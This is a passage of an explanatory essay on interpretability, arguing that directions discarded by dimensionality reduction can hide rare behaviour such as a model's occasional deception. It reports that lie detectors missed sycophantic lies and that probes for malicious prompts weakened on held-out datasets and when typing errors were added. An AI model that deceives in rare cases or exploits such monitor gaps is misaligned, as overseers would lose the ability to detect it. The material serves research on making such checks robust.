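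Changing the model can degrade results less than changing the inputs. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that autoencoders trained on a base model's activations reconstructed its chat version's activations nearly as well as autoencoders trained on the chat version, and vice versa. The main comparison used web text for both models and excluded tokens whose activations had unusually large norms, on which transfer failed.

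### Why this matters for safety claims

Researchers want to use interpretability to rule out dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that has not yet occurred. If a model deceives its users only in rare circumstances, a dataset of ordinary text may contain no examples. If a behaviour occurs in one text in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 texts has a 90% chance of missing it. The directions involved might then have almost no variance, and any cutoff based on the spectrum would discard them. An analysis of those texts could support a claim about how the model processes similar texts, but not the claim that the model has no mechanism for deception.

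Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. Early research on the retina used simple bars and grids, but some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Friedman and colleagues point out that no experiment with the simpler images could have revealed what these cells do.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly. Ying and colleagues' results are an example. Someone who tested a lie detector only on the five kinds of truth would have found that it generalised well, and might have trusted it to catch sycophantic lies. Adding sycophantic lies to the training data fixes that failure, but Ying and colleagues caution that new kinds of deception may still escape a broadly trained detector.

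Users can also search for inputs that cause failures, so a low average error on any fixed collection of texts is not enough. A guarantee would have to limit the effect of the discarded directions on every input.

### A proposed bound on discarded directions

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) proposes a research programme to find such limits. The programme builds on renormalisation, the method of gradually removing fine details that Bradde and Bialek applied to PCA. It aims to separate a network's features into relevant and irrelevant ones, then prove that disturbing only the irrelevant ones can't change a chosen quantity by more than a small amount ε. That quantity might be the model's accuracy on a task or the output of a test for deception.

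A simple version shows what the proof would require. Suppose that moving an activation by a distance r within the discarded subspace never changes the output by more than Lr. Replacing x with its simplified version then changes the output by at most

L · ‖(I − P)(x − m)‖.

To keep this below ε, a researcher needs an upper bound on L, which depends on the later layers, and another on the length of the discarded part for every permitted input. A covariance spectrum gives neither, because it contains only average squared lengths. Multiplying the worst-case effects of the layers gives a valid value for L, but usually one too large to be useful. For example, if each of 32 layers could double a disturbance, L would be about four billion.

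Greenspan and colleagues borrow the term "dangerously irrelevant" from physics for a feature that shrinks as fine details are removed but still affects large-scale behaviour. In a standard example, a system settles at the value of M that minimises the energy −M² + uM⁴. For positive u, the minimum is at M² = 1/(2u). If u is 0.01, M² is 50, but if u is dropped because it is small, there is no minimum and M grows without limit. In a neural network, a low-variance component could have a similarly large effect by switching a much larger component on or off.

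The programme is still far from providing a bound for a large language model. In future work, Greenspan and colleagues want to develop a toy model for studying the separation between relevant and irrelevant features, and then a general tool for real networks. They think that much existing research is closer to a practical tool than it may seem. But they acknowledge that researchers do not yet know the right way to order a network's features by scale, that the methods may need too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones.

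They expect a probabilistic guarantee to be more achievable than a strict one, but it would have to specify which inputs the probabilities refer to. A guarantee that covered only midday and dusk photographs could still fail on photographs taken in winter.

### Checks across datasets

Without a proof, researchers can still look for failures. Each of the following checks would catch the snow direction under some conditions.

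The earlier test on two halves of a dataset can also be applied to two different datasets. It compares the share of the new dataset's variance that the old top k directions capture with the share that the new top k capture. In the example, the old top 50 directions capture 79% of the winter variance, while the top 50 winter directions capture about 99%. The average overlap between the two subspaces would hide this gap, because they share 49 of their 50 directions and so overlap by 98%. Two halves of the same dataset provide a baseline for how much of the gap comes from sampling noise.

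**Measuring the discarded part on held-out distributions** with the old projection and the old mean captures both terms of the error formula. It helps to check individual inputs as well as the average, which can hide a few large errors. In the old photographs the average squared error was 10, but it was about 9 for ordinary photographs and about 1,000 for each snowy one. Listing the photographs with the largest errors would have revealed the snow before anyone collected winter photographs, if the old set contained at least a few snowy ones.

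Holding out a whole dataset at a time gives a more realistic test than holding out random examples. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes on 29 datasets to detect malicious prompts. When they held out a random fifth of the examples, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out entire datasets, the scores of five kinds of probe fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, and varied greatly with the dataset held out. Adding a few common typing errors to each message also reduced the share of malicious prompts that the linear probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

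Testing a simplified model on new inputs requires comparing its predictions with those of the original model, not only with the correct answers. One-hot attention was more accurate than the original on deeply nested brackets, so accuracy alone would have made an unfaithful simplification look like an improvement.

One way to test whether the discarded directions matter is to replace the discarded part of one activation with that of another from a different dataset, then run the remaining layers. These replacements are closer than random noise to the combinations of values that real inputs produce. If the output changes much more when the replacements come from winter photographs than when they come from the old ones, the discarded directions are not safe to ignore for winter photographs.

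Random perturbations can easily miss a single important direction. In the 462 discarded dimensions, a random step of length 31.6 typically moves the activation only about 1.5 along w, while snow moves it by the full 31.6. A gradient search is more sensitive because it looks for the step within the discarded subspace that changes the output most. The researcher should limit the step to lengths seen on held-out inputs, since a large enough step will disrupt almost any network. If the search finds a harmful direction, the researcher can add it to the kept set and search again. If it finds none, it may still have missed one, so the result is evidence of robustness but not the bound Greenspan and colleagues are looking for.
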